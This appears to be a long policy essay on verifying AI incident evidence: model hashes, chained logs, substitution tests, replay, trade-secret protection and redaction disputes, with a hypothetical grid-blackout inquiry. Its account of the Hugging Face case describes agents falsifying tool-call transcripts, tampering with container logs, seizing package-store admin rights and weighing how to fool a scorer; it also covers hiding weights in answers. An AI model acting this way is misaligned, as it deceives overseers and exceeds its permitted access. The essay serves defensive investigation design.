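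Short texts such as system prompts need more care, because someone who suspects what the text says can hash a guess and compare the two hashes. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before hashing it and revealing that number only to the investigator.

Suppose a developer registers a model's hash on March 1. On June 10, a bank is hacked, and the developer says this model did it. In July, an investigator hashes the file on the developer's disk and gets the registered value. The match shows that the file is identical to the one registered on March 1, so nobody retrained it after the break-in. But it does not show that the developer's servers were running this file on June 10. They might have been running another version, or a person might have typed the commands. The hash also doesn't cover the system prompt, the tools or any adapter. An adapter is a small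 separate file of changes that fine-tuning can produce and that a server loads alongside the original weights. It can change the model's behaviour considerably while the hash of the main file still matches.

A hash mismatch may have a harmless cause, since saving the same weights in another file format or compressing them changes the hash. The developer therefore has to register every form of the model it runs, along with the adapters and prompts.

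OpenAI never intended to release the research model in the Hugging Face case, so registering models only on release would have missed it. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident says agents were already leaving one another notes during training runs in May. The register would therefore need to include unfinished versions that have access to tools. This would take little storage, because a developer that saved a version every hour would register about 23 kilobytes of hashes a month.

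A developer can still cheat in two ways. It can plan a fake incident far enough ahead to register the doctored model first. It could also register dozens of models and later name whichever one fits its story, so each registration should state what the model is for and where it will run.

### Logs that reveal later changes

A developer can protect its logs by chaining the entries together. Each new hash covers both the latest entry and the hash before it:

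*h*ₙ = hash(*h*ₙ₋₁, entry *n*).

If someone alters entry 500, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. The developer signs the newest hash and sends it to a second party every hour. Altering or removing an earlier entry after that creates a mismatch with the hash the second party holds, but entries added since the last hash was sent can still be changed undetected. The second party receives a few dozen bytes an hour and can't read the log, so it doesn't become another target for thieves. It would need an encrypted copy of the log to restore entries that the developer deletes.

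The web already relies on logs of this type. In 2011, intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the certificates browsers use to recognise genuine websites, and created false certificates for Google and others. Google engineers then developed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs whose operators can only add entries. Each log combines the hashes of its entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single hash covers every entry. Proving that one entry belongs to a log of a million takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, and reveals none of the other entries. An investigator allowed to see one transcript could use the same method to confirm that it was in the developer's log on a certain date.

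Each entry also has to identify the model that produced it. For every run, the serving software could record an identifier, the hashes of the weights, adapter and system prompt, the sampling settings and the random seed (the number from which the software derives its random choices). Other systems the agent uses should record the same identifier. According to OpenAI's report, many of its runs shared one credential for the store of software packages. Investigators can't trace an action to a particular run from a shared credential alone. OpenAI stopped giving the credential to new research runs in early July, after agents had used it to gain administrator rights.

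A chained log shows that nobody has changed an entry since someone wrote it. The entry may have been false from the start.

### False and missing entries in OpenAI's transcripts

Wijk and colleagues found that agents in the Hugging Face attack had falsified tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%. On July 9, agents began sharing a method for inserting false text before a command's real output. By July 11, they could suppress the real output, and soon afterwards they could run a different command from the one in the transcript. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST", and a chained log would have preserved that false output.

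All the falsified calls the team noticed were small, obvious tests, and the transcripts still showed the preparations for them. But its AI reviewers missed some cases that the team found by other means, so the team expects the true share to be somewhat higher. It also could not rule out subtler falsification.

At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Some edited or deleted log files inside their own containers, the isolated environments they worked in. This didn't affect the transcripts OpenAI supplied, because a separate mechanism had recorded those. The team found no agent that had successfully rewritten earlier entries by July 13. Developers should therefore keep the authoritative log on a system that agents can't reach. The package store was a poor place for evidence, since agents had administrator rights over an earlier installation from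 June 26 until OpenAI took it offline on July 5.

Most transcripts were also missing small parts. When the system reset a container to an earlier state, the agent's recent history disappeared from its transcript. The team estimates that resets erased the record of 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the message board. Other transcripts ended too early. Three of the messages the team examined were dated between 30 minutes and about 3.5 hours after the transcripts of the agents that wrote them appeared to end.

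The transcripts also lacked exact times for individual actions, so the team estimated them. To test its method, the team hid times it knew from agents' clock readings and estimated them from neighbouring readings. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the largest error was about nine hours. The estimates are accurate enough to establish the stages of an attack, but may not be accurate enough to match a single action to a line in the victim's log, especially where the transcript has few clock readings.

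To check whether the transcripts were complete, the team traced 100 sampled messages. It found the exact action that sent 93 of them and only a likely author for nearly all the others. (The published breakdown adds up to 101, so one of its smaller counts must be wrong.) This result is consistent with a true share of messages traceable to an exact action between about 86% and 97%.

This was a good test for accidental gaps, but it could not reveal an agent that never wrote on the board. It also offers little protection against deliberate removal, because OpenAI supplied both sets of records. Someone who deleted a transcript together with its messages would have left nothing to trace. There is no sign that OpenAI did this. The company also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings. This added another expert check, but not an independent record from the time of the attack.

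### Detecting a swapped model through queries

A remote investigator can't hash the weights, so they have to judge the model by its answers. Most research on this problem concerns companies that sell access to a named model and may save money by secretly using a cheaper one.

Asking the model what it is does little to confirm its identity. Cai, Shi and colleagues found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that a system prompt could usually make a model claim another identity. They also trained classifiers to distinguish a model's text from a compressed copy's, but the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

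Better tests compare the answers with a trusted copy of the claimed model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, rank each answer among answers from such a copy. If both come from the same model, the ranks should be spread evenly. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, instead measure how improbable each answer would be coming from the claimed model. Their test works as follows:

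1. Run the trusted copy over each answer and calculate how surprising its words are, compared with what the model would normally produce.
2. Adjust for the service's settings by finding the temperature (the setting for how random the answers are) that best fits the whole batch.
3. Count the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising.
4. Raise the alarm if the count exceeds what honest services with various settings would produce.

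One version of the test raised an alarm once eight of 200 answers looked odd. A substitute model that writes 10% of the answers contributes about 20, and around eight of those must look odd to trigger the alarm. The table gives the detection rates when various models secretly wrote 10% of 200 answers that should have come from Qwen3.8-27B, an open model.

| Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
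|---|---|---|
| A model from another developer | 100% | 100% |
| A smaller model from the same family | 83% | 99% |
| The previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| The previous release, from its developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 services presumed honest. Under the same conditions, Mei and colleagues tried an adapted version of Zhu and colleagues' test on 10% substitutions, and it detected none of them. However, Mei and colleagues were comparing rival tests with their own, and they required every test to tolerate a wide range of honest settings.

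An investigator without the weights can compare the model's answers with its earlier ones. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly send the letter "x" and record the probabilities of the first word or word fragment in the reply. On 290 altered versions of five small models, the method reached an AUROC of 0.915 out of 1, and it could detect even a single step of fine-tuning. But only 23% of the services they could reach through the gateway OpenRouter returned probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) use only the text of the replies. They look for prompts on which two possible first words are almost tied, since a tiny change in the model can break the tie. They report accuracy comparable to methods that use probabilities.

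Detecting a substituted model is a different problem for an investigator than for a customer, because the developer recognises the investigator's login and can use a substitute for every answer. This is easier to detect than a substitute used for one answer in ten. But the most tempting substitute is a slightly retrained version of the incident model, which may resemble the original more closely than a previous release does. Cai and colleagues also warn that a provider could recognise test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

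Comparing answers over time therefore seems more promising, but somebody must have collected the earlier answers. Customers or a regulator could collect them for a released model. For an unreleased one, the developer would have to deposit sample answers and probabilities when it registered the hash. A difference would not prove dishonesty, because new chips or serving software can also change the output.

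### Replaying the recorded inputs

An investigator who can run the weights can check whether they produced the recorded text. Repeating the run isn't enough, because large models don't always give the same output for the same prompt. One cause is rounding, which can differ between chips and, on the same chip, can vary with the other requests being processed. If a rounding difference changes one token, all the text after it can change too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 runs, even though it was set to choose the most probable token every time.

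Karvonen and colleagues avoid this by checking the text one token at a time. They feed the whole recorded text into a trusted copy of the model and calculate, at each position, which token it would have chosen after the recorded words so far, using the original random seed. A mismatch then doesn't affect later positions. More than 98% of tokens matched in their tests. At exactly 98%, with independent mismatches, the chance that a freely repeated answer of 500 tokens would be identical is

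0.98⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004, or about 1 in 24,000.

The verifier therefore averages the size of the mismatches over many tokens and compares the result with that of honest runs. At a 1% false alarm rate, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a copy compressed to 4 bits per parameter within 300 tokens. Subtler changes took thousands of tokens to detect. When the original run and the check used different chips, the standard version of the method missed the smallest changes to one of the three models, such as a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. Using the same chips and software for both solved this. The largest model tested had 30 billion parameters, so the error rates may not apply to frontier models.

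The check works only if the developer logged the seed. Without the seed, the investigator can measure how probable the recorded words were, but this may take five to ten times as much text, and a dishonest operator can defeat it by adjusting the temperature.

Replay can also protect the weights. An intruder who controls a developer's server might hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes re-running answers to detect this, because a model following its normal sampling procedure has little freedom to produce text with a hidden message.

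A successful replay shows that the model could have produced the text from the recorded inputs. For an agent, those inputs include its tools' output. The agent that saw "SPOOFTEST" would react the same way on replay, so the test would pass even though the tool output was false. Only a record from the tool itself, or from the system it acted on, could reveal the falsification.

Replay also can't show whether someone picked the run from many others. If a model does something alarming only rarely, a developer can run it thousands of times until it does, discard the other transcripts, and present the alarming one as an accident. Every token will still replay correctly. To expose this, investigators would need a log of all the runs, with hashes that the developer had already given to someone else.

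### Which checks each arrangement permits

The table assumes that an outside party holds hashes of the model and logs from before the incident. Without those hashes, the investigator can still run many of the tests but has nothing independent to compare the files with.

| Arrangement | What the investigator can check | What rests on the developer's word |
|---|---|---|
| Remote query-only access | Whether answers match an earlier sample; whether any records supplied match the registered hashes | Which file is answering, unless hardware attests to it |
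| On-site inspection | The hash of the model file; replay; gaps between different sets of records | That its machines report hashes and replay results honestly; that it has shown every relevant record |
| Secure enclave | The attested hash; replay of passages that the investigator chooses privately | That the records entering the enclave are complete and were true when written |
| Time-limited custody | The hash and replay on the investigator's own machines | That it handed over every relevant file, setting and record |

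On-site inspectors can rely less on the developer by bringing their own hashing program, but an operating system that has been tampered with could still give that program a different file. Enclaves and custody largely solve this problem, but they are no better than the other arrangements at showing what happened on the day of the incident. Investigators have to establish that from the day's logs and any records held by victims or other outsiders. A sealed copy taken on the first day of an inquiry protects against later changes to the weights, but inspectors can't use it to detect changes made the day before.

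If nobody registered the model or the logs in advance and no outsider saw the incident, an investigator can't distinguish an accident from a staged incident, even with full custody of both. The investigator can report that the model behaves as claimed under test, but would have only the claimant's word that it did so unprompted on the date in question. That is weak grounds for emergency powers if the claimant stands to gain from them.

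## Trade secrets in notes, memories and published reports

Investigators remember what they learn from a developer's model and records, even if they examined them in a locked room or enclave. They also keep notes, and eventually they have to publish enough for outsiders to believe their findings. At that stage, protection of the developer's secrets depends on the law, the investigators' working habits and what the two sides have agreed about the report.

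### Secrets that a developer has shared

Information can remain a trade secret after its owner shares it. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 requires the owner to have taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret, and the European Union's trade secrets directive of the same year requires reasonable steps "under the circumstances". Courts look for ordinary precautions, such as confidentiality agreements, passwords, labels on documents and limits on who may read them. A developer can therefore show its training records to ten investigators who have signed confidentiality agreements and still claim the records as a trade secret.

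When a government discloses trade secrets it required a company to submit, whether it owes compensation can depend on the law in force at the time of submission. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned health and safety data on pesticides that Monsanto had given to the US Environmental Protection Agency. From 1972 to 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that a company marked as a trade secret, and the Supreme Court held that breaking this guarantee could require the government to pay compensation. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted later, because Congress had changed the law and the company knew what the agency might do with the data. A legislature that wants AI incident reports to reveal more could also change the law, provided it sets the new terms before developers submit their information.

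Trade secret law also covers information people remember. In 2008, Ohio's supreme court held that a client list was still a trade secret after a former employee had memorised it. But using a memorised secret is harder to prove than copying a file. The EU directive also lets employees keep using the experience and skills they gained honestly in a job. An investigator who has studied several developers' training methods will be better at judging the next developer's, and nobody can cleanly separate that skill from the secrets the investigator learned along the way.

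A US federal official who reveals a trade secret without legal authority faces up to a year in prison and loses their job. Someone who steals one for profit faces up to ten years, or fifteen if they intend to benefit a foreign government. The rule for officials doesn't cover the staff of an independent nonprofit such as METR, who are liable to the developer under their contract and the general law.

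An agency that holds a developer's records may receive requests to release them. The US Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In a 2019 case about shops' income from food stamps, the Supreme Court held that information counts as confidential at least when its owner keeps it private in practice and the government has given an assurance of privacy. EU law also lets institutions withhold records if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. The US exemption has no public-interest test. Neither law covers a private investigator's files, which protects the developer but leaves the public with only what the investigator publishes.

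Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires everyone involved in applying the act to keep information confidential, expressly including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data, and they must secure it and delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. Deleting data leaves thieves less time to steal it but could also destroy evidence needed for a later appeal, so an authority should decide early when that purpose ends.

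The article makes an exception for disclosures the trade secrets directive permits, such as exposing wrongdoing to protect the general public interest. The American equivalent is narrower and gives immunity to people who report a suspected crime or other violation in confidence to a government official or a lawyer. An employee who told METR's investigators the same thing would not have that immunity.

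### Publishing a secret when safety requires it

The NTSB may publish information related to a trade secret to protect health and safety, even if the company objects. It must first notify the company and let it comment, in writing or in a closed session, unless the delay would be harmful. Any release must preserve as much confidentiality as possible.

The board is not allowed to publish cockpit recordings, but it must publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant to the accident. A similar rule would suit a model's chain of thought, because investigators could publish the reasoning that led to an attack and withhold the millions of words around it.

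The Chemical Weapons Convention gives more weight to secrecy. Under its Confidentiality Annex, inspectors' reports may contain only facts relevant to compliance. The OPCW can release information about a state with that state's express consent. Without that consent, it may release confidential material only through procedures that limit release strictly to the needs of the convention. Its staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. If a staff member leaks confidential information, the director-general can discipline them and, in serious cases, waive their immunity so that a national court can try them. The organisation is not liable for its staff's leaks, so a company that lost a secret this way might be able to pursue only the person who leaked it.

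The two bodies publish for different reasons. The OPCW reports to governments, which can act on a confidential finding, whereas the NTSB can't order an airline to change anything and has to persuade. METR also has to persuade, and it lacks the NTSB's legal powers, so an AI investigator like METR has more need of the NTSB's rule. A regulator that can order a developer to fix a fault could keep more of the evidence confidential, but outsiders would then have to trust the regulator.

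### Rules for people who know too much

METR keeps its most sensitive categories of data behind information barriers, but barriers in a computer system can't stop staff from revealing secrets over lunch. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) also describes rules for conversation. METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and staff use it even when everyone present knows which model it is. New employees practise answering awkward questions in live mock sessions. METR also logs slips and near-misses and reviews each one.

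Its list of easy mistakes includes naming a sensitive meeting in a calendar that appears on a screen outside the room, and betting on public prediction markets with inside knowledge. Staff should also avoid confirming that they have no access to something. If a journalist knows that an investigator is working with one of four developers, the journalist can work out which one from honest denials about the other three.

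An investigator may hold several rivals' secrets at once. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all supplied non-public information and access to their most capable internal models. Assigning separate staff to each developer limits what any one person could pass on. But with three investigators per developer, the number METR and Redwood sent to OpenAI, four simultaneous inquiries would need 12 people, and the teams could not help one another. Separate teams could also miss a pattern, since each might treat a behaviour as a one-off when another team had seen it too. The teams could compare descriptions of what the agents did without sharing the developers' training methods, at least until they needed to explain the cause.

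Cooling-off periods address the risk of an investigator changing jobs. A ban on joining a rival would be hard to enforce in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and METR are based, because state law voids most agreements that stop people from taking work. Federal trade secret law also forbids courts from blocking a new job merely because of what the person knows. A contract can still require the investigator to keep secrets confidential, and the investigating organisation can promise not to assign the same person to a rival's case for a year or two. Neither measure would reliably protect a secret short enough to remember, since a former investigator could recommend the technique to a new employer without saying where it came from.

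If investigators leave their detailed notes in the developer's building, their report may be less accurate. While editing away from OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues included a story about an agent under pressure to sacrifice its own run for the group, but they could not confirm from their material that the agent had sacrificed it. They also reconstructed a message in that exchange from two fragments and were not sure they had joined them correctly. Another visit to check the finished text against the transcripts would probably have settled both points.

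### Which AI tools may read the evidence

When investigators use a commercial AI service to read evidence, the company that runs the service receives the evidence too. The service may also block the request. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that commercial services' safety filters blocked the company's breach logs because they contained real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, published by DeepLearning.AI, identifies the models Hugging Face tried as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

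Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines. The company says this let it finish in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reports that the choice of model attracted even more attention than the attack. For confidentiality, where the model ran mattered more than where it was developed, since no attack data or stolen credentials left Hugging Face's systems. The company advises others to have a capable model vetted and ready before an incident.

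OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* argues that the provider's model could have done the work, but the provider could not check who was asking. OpenMined suggests giving providers verifiable evidence that the logs came from the victim's own systems and that an authorised team was analysing them. A provider could then make a narrow exception to its filters. OpenMined has an interest in this remedy because it develops the technology for it. The exception alone would not keep the logs from the provider.

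Similar filters at OpenAI interfered with the METR team's analysis until OpenAI let the team use GPT-5.6 Sol without them. Wijk and colleagues call this access crucial. OpenAI could remove the filters because it controlled the model, and it learned no rival's secrets because the evidence was its own. Using another developer's hosted model would have made the analysis more independent of OpenAI, but it would have sent OpenAI's raw chains of thought to a competitor. An open-weight model in the inspection room would avoid both the reliance on OpenAI's model and the disclosure to a competitor.

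The confidentiality agreement should list the AI tools that may read the evidence, where they will run and who will keep their logs. It should also bar these tools from making any outside connection. The agents in the Hugging Face case posted more than 19,000 questions and requests on their message board, and an AI tool with internet access might act on one of them instead of reporting it.

### What OpenAI let the investigators publish

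OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information and used it in three rounds, on August 12, 20 and 24. The investigators published their report two days after the last round. OpenAI also commented on other matters, and the investigators changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response. OpenAI published its own report on the same day as theirs, and the investigators did not see it beforehand.

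The private version of the investigators' report quoted more than 100 excerpts from the agents' raw chains of thought. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, citing intellectual property. Wijk and colleagues chose which thirty to keep, so OpenAI could not pick only the flattering ones. They paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with brackets. One passage, in which an agent was considering whether its method of faking commands would fool the scorer, wasn't among the thirty. The investigators were too unsure of its meaning to paraphrase it, so readers can't interpret it themselves.

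Seventy more short excerpts would have been far too few to train a rival's model, so concern about distillation is unlikely to explain the limit. The excerpts might have revealed something about OpenAI's training methods, but an outsider can't tell.

Other redactions make the figures harder to check. Wijk and colleagues first calculated that resets had erased 7.5% of the agents' activity after they found the message board. They judged this too high and settled on 3–4%, but OpenAI redacted their reasons, so readers can't examine the correction. Readers can still compare the lower figure with the team's sample of 100 messages, two of which came from periods lost to resets.

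The report opens with a statement that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. If the two sides had been unable to agree on how to describe an important redaction, the disagreement would have been disclosed there. This is more useful than no statement, but it depends on the investigators' opinion of what was important.

A later METR study was a much harder test of such terms. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful, and METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement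 more than was ideal.

METR reported seeing no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, although it was not confident of this. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible obstacles. Readers therefore can't weigh the evidence for themselves.

METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk. According to a German translation of its redaction statement, posted by uncutnews.ch, the report contains a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. The Frontier Risk Report had different terms, under which the four developers had no right to approve the text, but any of them could have withdrawn without METR telling the public. METR admits that it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, partly to preserve its relationships with the companies.

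| METR project in 2026 | What the developer could do | What METR could tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, four developers | Redact or anonymise its non-public information, or leave silently before approving any for release | Whether it considered a redaction highly relevant to its conclusions |
| Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI | Redact non-public information beyond the general scope and terms | Whether important redactions remained that the text did not describe |
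| Study of AI-assisted research, Anthropic | Redact any non-public information | Its overall conclusions, and how far they relied on redacted evidence |

Of these terms, silent withdrawal is the most dangerous after an incident. Readers can see that a redacted page has something missing, but if the developer silently ended an inquiry, they would never learn that it had begun.

### Secrecy that hides a fault

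A developer can use a real trade secret to conceal a mistake. New York City's crime laboratory wrote its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool, to estimate whether a suspect's DNA was present in a mixed sample, and resisted showing defendants the source code. In 2016, a federal judge ordered the laboratory to let a defence expert read it. The expert found that the program discarded some data in a way that its users might not have noticed. The code stayed under a protective order until 2017, when the judge lifted the order at the request of the news organisation ProPublica. The laboratory defended its results, but outsiders could not check its claims while the code was secret.

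METR's work at Anthropic offers a milder example. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR read both the public and private versions of a risk report Anthropic issued in August. METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". People with only the public version could not have made this comparison, though METR's conclusion doesn't prove that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone.

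Details left out of a report can also escape review because they aren't labelled as redactions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's February report contained no specific redactions for METR to assess. But Anthropic's report relied heavily on internal tests and surveys that it only summarised, and METR did not review whether leaving out the details was appropriate. An investigator's terms should therefore cover evidence that the developer never put into the draft.

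Secrecy can also help someone exaggerate an incident. A developer could release a few alarming lines of reasoning and withhold all the uneventful runs as confidential. The number of runs is rarely much of a secret, so investigators should insist on publishing at least a rounded figure.

Developers reply that they will share less if investigators can't protect what they learn. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. That argument applies to techniques that speed up research, but not to a missing safeguard, because a rival would gain little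 by omitting the same safeguard.

The nuclear industry provides better evidence that confidentiality can encourage candour. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American power companies set up an institute to study safety problems at their plants. It gave its reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on condition that the commission did not publish them. A campaign group sued for access. In 1992, a federal appeals court ruled that the government could withhold commercial information that a company had volunteered and would not normally make public, partly because companies might otherwise stop volunteering it. The commission kept receiving the reports, which remained unpublished.

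Promising secrecy in return for cooperation makes most sense when the developer can refuse to cooperate. An investigator with legal power to demand evidence has less need to make that promise, though it still needs engineers to explain the records. The law can also encourage candour without hiding the findings. For example, anyone can read an NTSB report, but nobody may use it as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over the accident.

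### Who should decide a disputed redaction

Suppose investigators conclude that a training method taught a developer's agents to obey strangers. They want to describe the method so that other developers can avoid it, but the developer says the method is a trade secret.

If the developer decides what to redact, it can remove the cause of the incident from the report. The investigators' main remedy is to tell readers that something important is missing without revealing what it is, as METR's embedded team at Anthropic may do. That puts some pressure on the developer, but readers still don't learn the cause.

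If the investigators decide what to publish, they may misjudge which details would help a rival. They also benefit from a striking report. A developer that expected to lose every dispute would try to keep the method from them, which would leave them with less to publish than if the developer could veto what they published.

A neutral third party is the better choice for disputes over findings that matter to safety. In EU competition cases, for example, a hearing officer outside the investigating department decides whether the European Commission may disclose something a company calls a business secret. If the officer allows disclosure, the company has at least a week to go to court before it happens. In American freedom-of-information cases, agencies often have to list each item they withheld and why, and a judge can read the disputed pages in private. METR's table of redacted evidence is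 a step towards such a list, but no one had the power to overrule Anthropic.

The third party would need to ask whether the information is really secret, whether a finding or safety recommendation depends on it, and whether a less specific description would be enough. In the invented case, the third party might let the investigators report that the training rewarded agents for following other agents' requests, while withholding the data and settings that made the method work. Other developers could then check for the same fault.

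The disputed passage should stay out of the report until the decision, because investigators can restore a wrongly redacted sentence later but can't recall a published secret. The investigators should be free to publish the rest at once, and the third party should have to decide within days or weeks, so that the developer can't use disputes to delay bad news. Urgent danger would justify an exception like the NTSB's.

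No law provides a hearing officer for a voluntary AI investigation, so the developer and the investigators would have to name one in their contract before anyone sees the evidence. They could perhaps choose a retired judge with a technical adviser, but both would then also know the secret. If the developer refused to agree to one, the investigators would have to either start on its terms or tell the public why they had not started.

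## Combining the arrangements in one investigation

An investigator can begin with the arrangements that put the least at risk and move on to the others only for a stated reason. The hypothetical case below follows that order.

Early on a Monday, 44 circuit breakers open across the north of a country, and 400,000 homes lose power for six hours. On Tuesday, an AI developer based in that country announces that its model was responsible. The grid operator had been using the model as an agent to plan maintenance, and the developer says the agent attacked the network on its own initiative. That evening, the government invokes emergency powers that let it take control of any advanced model in the country.

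In this hypothetical case, an international body begins investigating at noon on Wednesday. It has 72 hours to reach a first finding and 60 days to reach a full one. No such body exists today, so the case assumes a treaty that gives it a right of access. All three main witnesses have a motive to mislead it. The developer may want its model to look formidable, the operator may prefer to blame a rogue AI rather than its own staff, and the government has already gained powers because of the rogue AI story.

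### Five stages and the reasons for moving on

| Stage | Questions it helps to answer | New exposure | What justifies the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register hashes and seal a copy (hours 0–6) | Which model ran; whether anyone alters the records from now on | An encrypted copy outside the developer | Nothing more: queries begin once the hashes are on record |
| Query the model and read transcripts (hours 6–72) | What it did; whether it would do it again | A login to a model that may be able to attack a grid; transcripts that describe the grid's weak points | Records that conflict or seem incomplete |
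| Send a team on site (days 4–20) | What it did, in full; whether the records are genuine; how training contributed | Trade secrets in the inspectors' notes and memories | A question about the model's internals, or a test the developer must not see |
| Run white-box tests in an enclave (days 15–40) | Why it acted; whether hidden triggers would make it act again | Weights on a machine that someone could attack physically | Both of the conditions for custody below |
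| Take working custody (days 40–60, if at all) | Whether it would do it again and why, tested on the investigator's own machines | A second usable copy of the weights | – |

Before each increase in access, the lead investigator writes down the open question, why current access is not enough to answer it, and what result would settle it. Working custody requires both a named open question that the investigator can answer with the weights and specific evidence against the developer or its government. A motive alone is not enough, because one or the other will have a motive in almost every case.

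The saving in risk can be large. With the rates invented earlier for custody (0.2 thefts a year and a fixed 3% for the handover), an investigator who took working custody for the whole 60 days would add

1 − 0.97 × exp(−0.2 × 60/365) = 6.1%

to the chance of theft. Twenty days at the end would add 4.1%. If only one investigation in four goes that far, the average falls to about 1%, plus a little for the sealed copies.

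### The first 72 hours

The body's local agents go straight to the developer's data centre. The model has a trillion parameters, so hashing it takes about half an hour, and writing an encrypted copy to a drive at 500 megabytes a second takes 67 minutes. The agents also hash the adapters, system prompts and logs. The hash of the weights matches one the developer registered in March, so nobody has retrained this file since the blackout.

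Meanwhile, the investigator asks neighbouring countries for their grid records. Countries on the same alternating-current network share one frequency, and when 400,000 homes drop off at once, the frequency rises slightly everywhere. Recorders abroad log the change within seconds. The investigator can use these records to confirm when the blackout happened, without help from the developer or the government, but not to identify who opened the breakers.

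By Wednesday evening, the investigator is querying the model remotely, using a simulated substation that the body built long before the incident. The investigator doesn't connect the model to the developer's agent tools. Hurel and colleagues rate that kind of access as a high risk for access persistence, because an attacker who plants a backdoor in a connected tool can return through it later.

The transcripts contain a maintenance ticket marked urgent that told the agent to isolate the northern substations. The investigator gives the model the same ticket 400 times. It opens the breakers in 12 runs, or 3%, and asks for confirmation in the rest. In another 400 runs without the ticket, it never opens them. The first finding, on Saturday at noon, gives a separate answer to each point:

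- The blackout happened when the developer said it did. Records from abroad confirm this.
- The file under examination is the one registered in March. Nobody has yet shown that it was running on Monday.
- The model sometimes opens breakers when a ticket tells it to. The tests do not support the claim that it acted on its own initiative.
- It is unknown whether the agent's commands opened the real breakers.

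These findings justify disconnecting the agent from the grid, which does not require emergency control over anyone's weights. They do not support taking over other developers' models.

### From the site visit to the final report

Six inspectors arrive on day 4. They find that all 44 openings in the operator's log match commands in the agent's transcript to within two seconds, which is good evidence of what the agent did. They then ask for the serving log, because the developer had supplied the transcript of only one run. It shows that the same ticket reached the model 30 times on Sunday night, each time in a fresh run. If the model complies 3% of the time and the runs are independent, then

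chance of at least one attack in 30 tries = 1 − 0.97³⁰ ≈ 60%.

The log fits two explanations for the repeated ticket. Someone who wanted an incident could have kept submitting it until the model caused one. The developer's innocent explanation is that the operator's software resubmits any ticket the agent has not completed.

The inspectors also find about 2,000 training examples in which a model obeys urgent tickets. The developer calls this ordinary training for grid work. But someone could also have added the examples to plant the habit, and the March registration doesn't rule out a plan made before then. The investigator now needs to test in the enclave whether the model responds to the exact wording of this ticket, as it might if someone had planted a trigger, or to urgent tickets in general. The developer must not see these tests, because it could work out which result would clear it.

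Inside the enclave, the investigator tries ten new wordings and compares the model's activations for each. The model complies with each wording between 2% and 4% of the time, and its activations are similar across all ten. This suggests a general weakness, although the tests may have missed a trigger.

The enclave is also the least proven part of the plan, since no publicly known trial appears to have used a model this large. Without a suitable enclave, the investigator would have to run the tests on site, let the developer see them, and give the results less weight.

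On day 40, the main open question is whether a person or the retry software submitted the ticket 30 times. Examining the weights can't settle that, so the first condition for custody isn't met and the copy stays sealed. The investigator spends the last 20 days reviewing the operator's login records and interviewing its staff. By day 60, the government can no longer maintain its central claim that a model attacked the grid unprompted, whether a person or the software submitted the ticket.

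The decision would be different if the enclave had been in a government data centre and its results had contradicted the remote tests. The investigator would then have a question about the model's behaviour and specific evidence that the state's machines might be unreliable, which would justify asking the key holders to open the sealed copy abroad for 20 days.

### The facility, the staff and the keys

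The body's secure facility should be in a country that has no leading AI developer and no close intelligence ties with one that does. The body also needs a headquarters agreement in which the host promises not to search the premises or seize what is inside, like the one the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has with the Netherlands. Such an agreement restrains the host but does not protect against another state's spies, as the Russian operation in The Hague showed.

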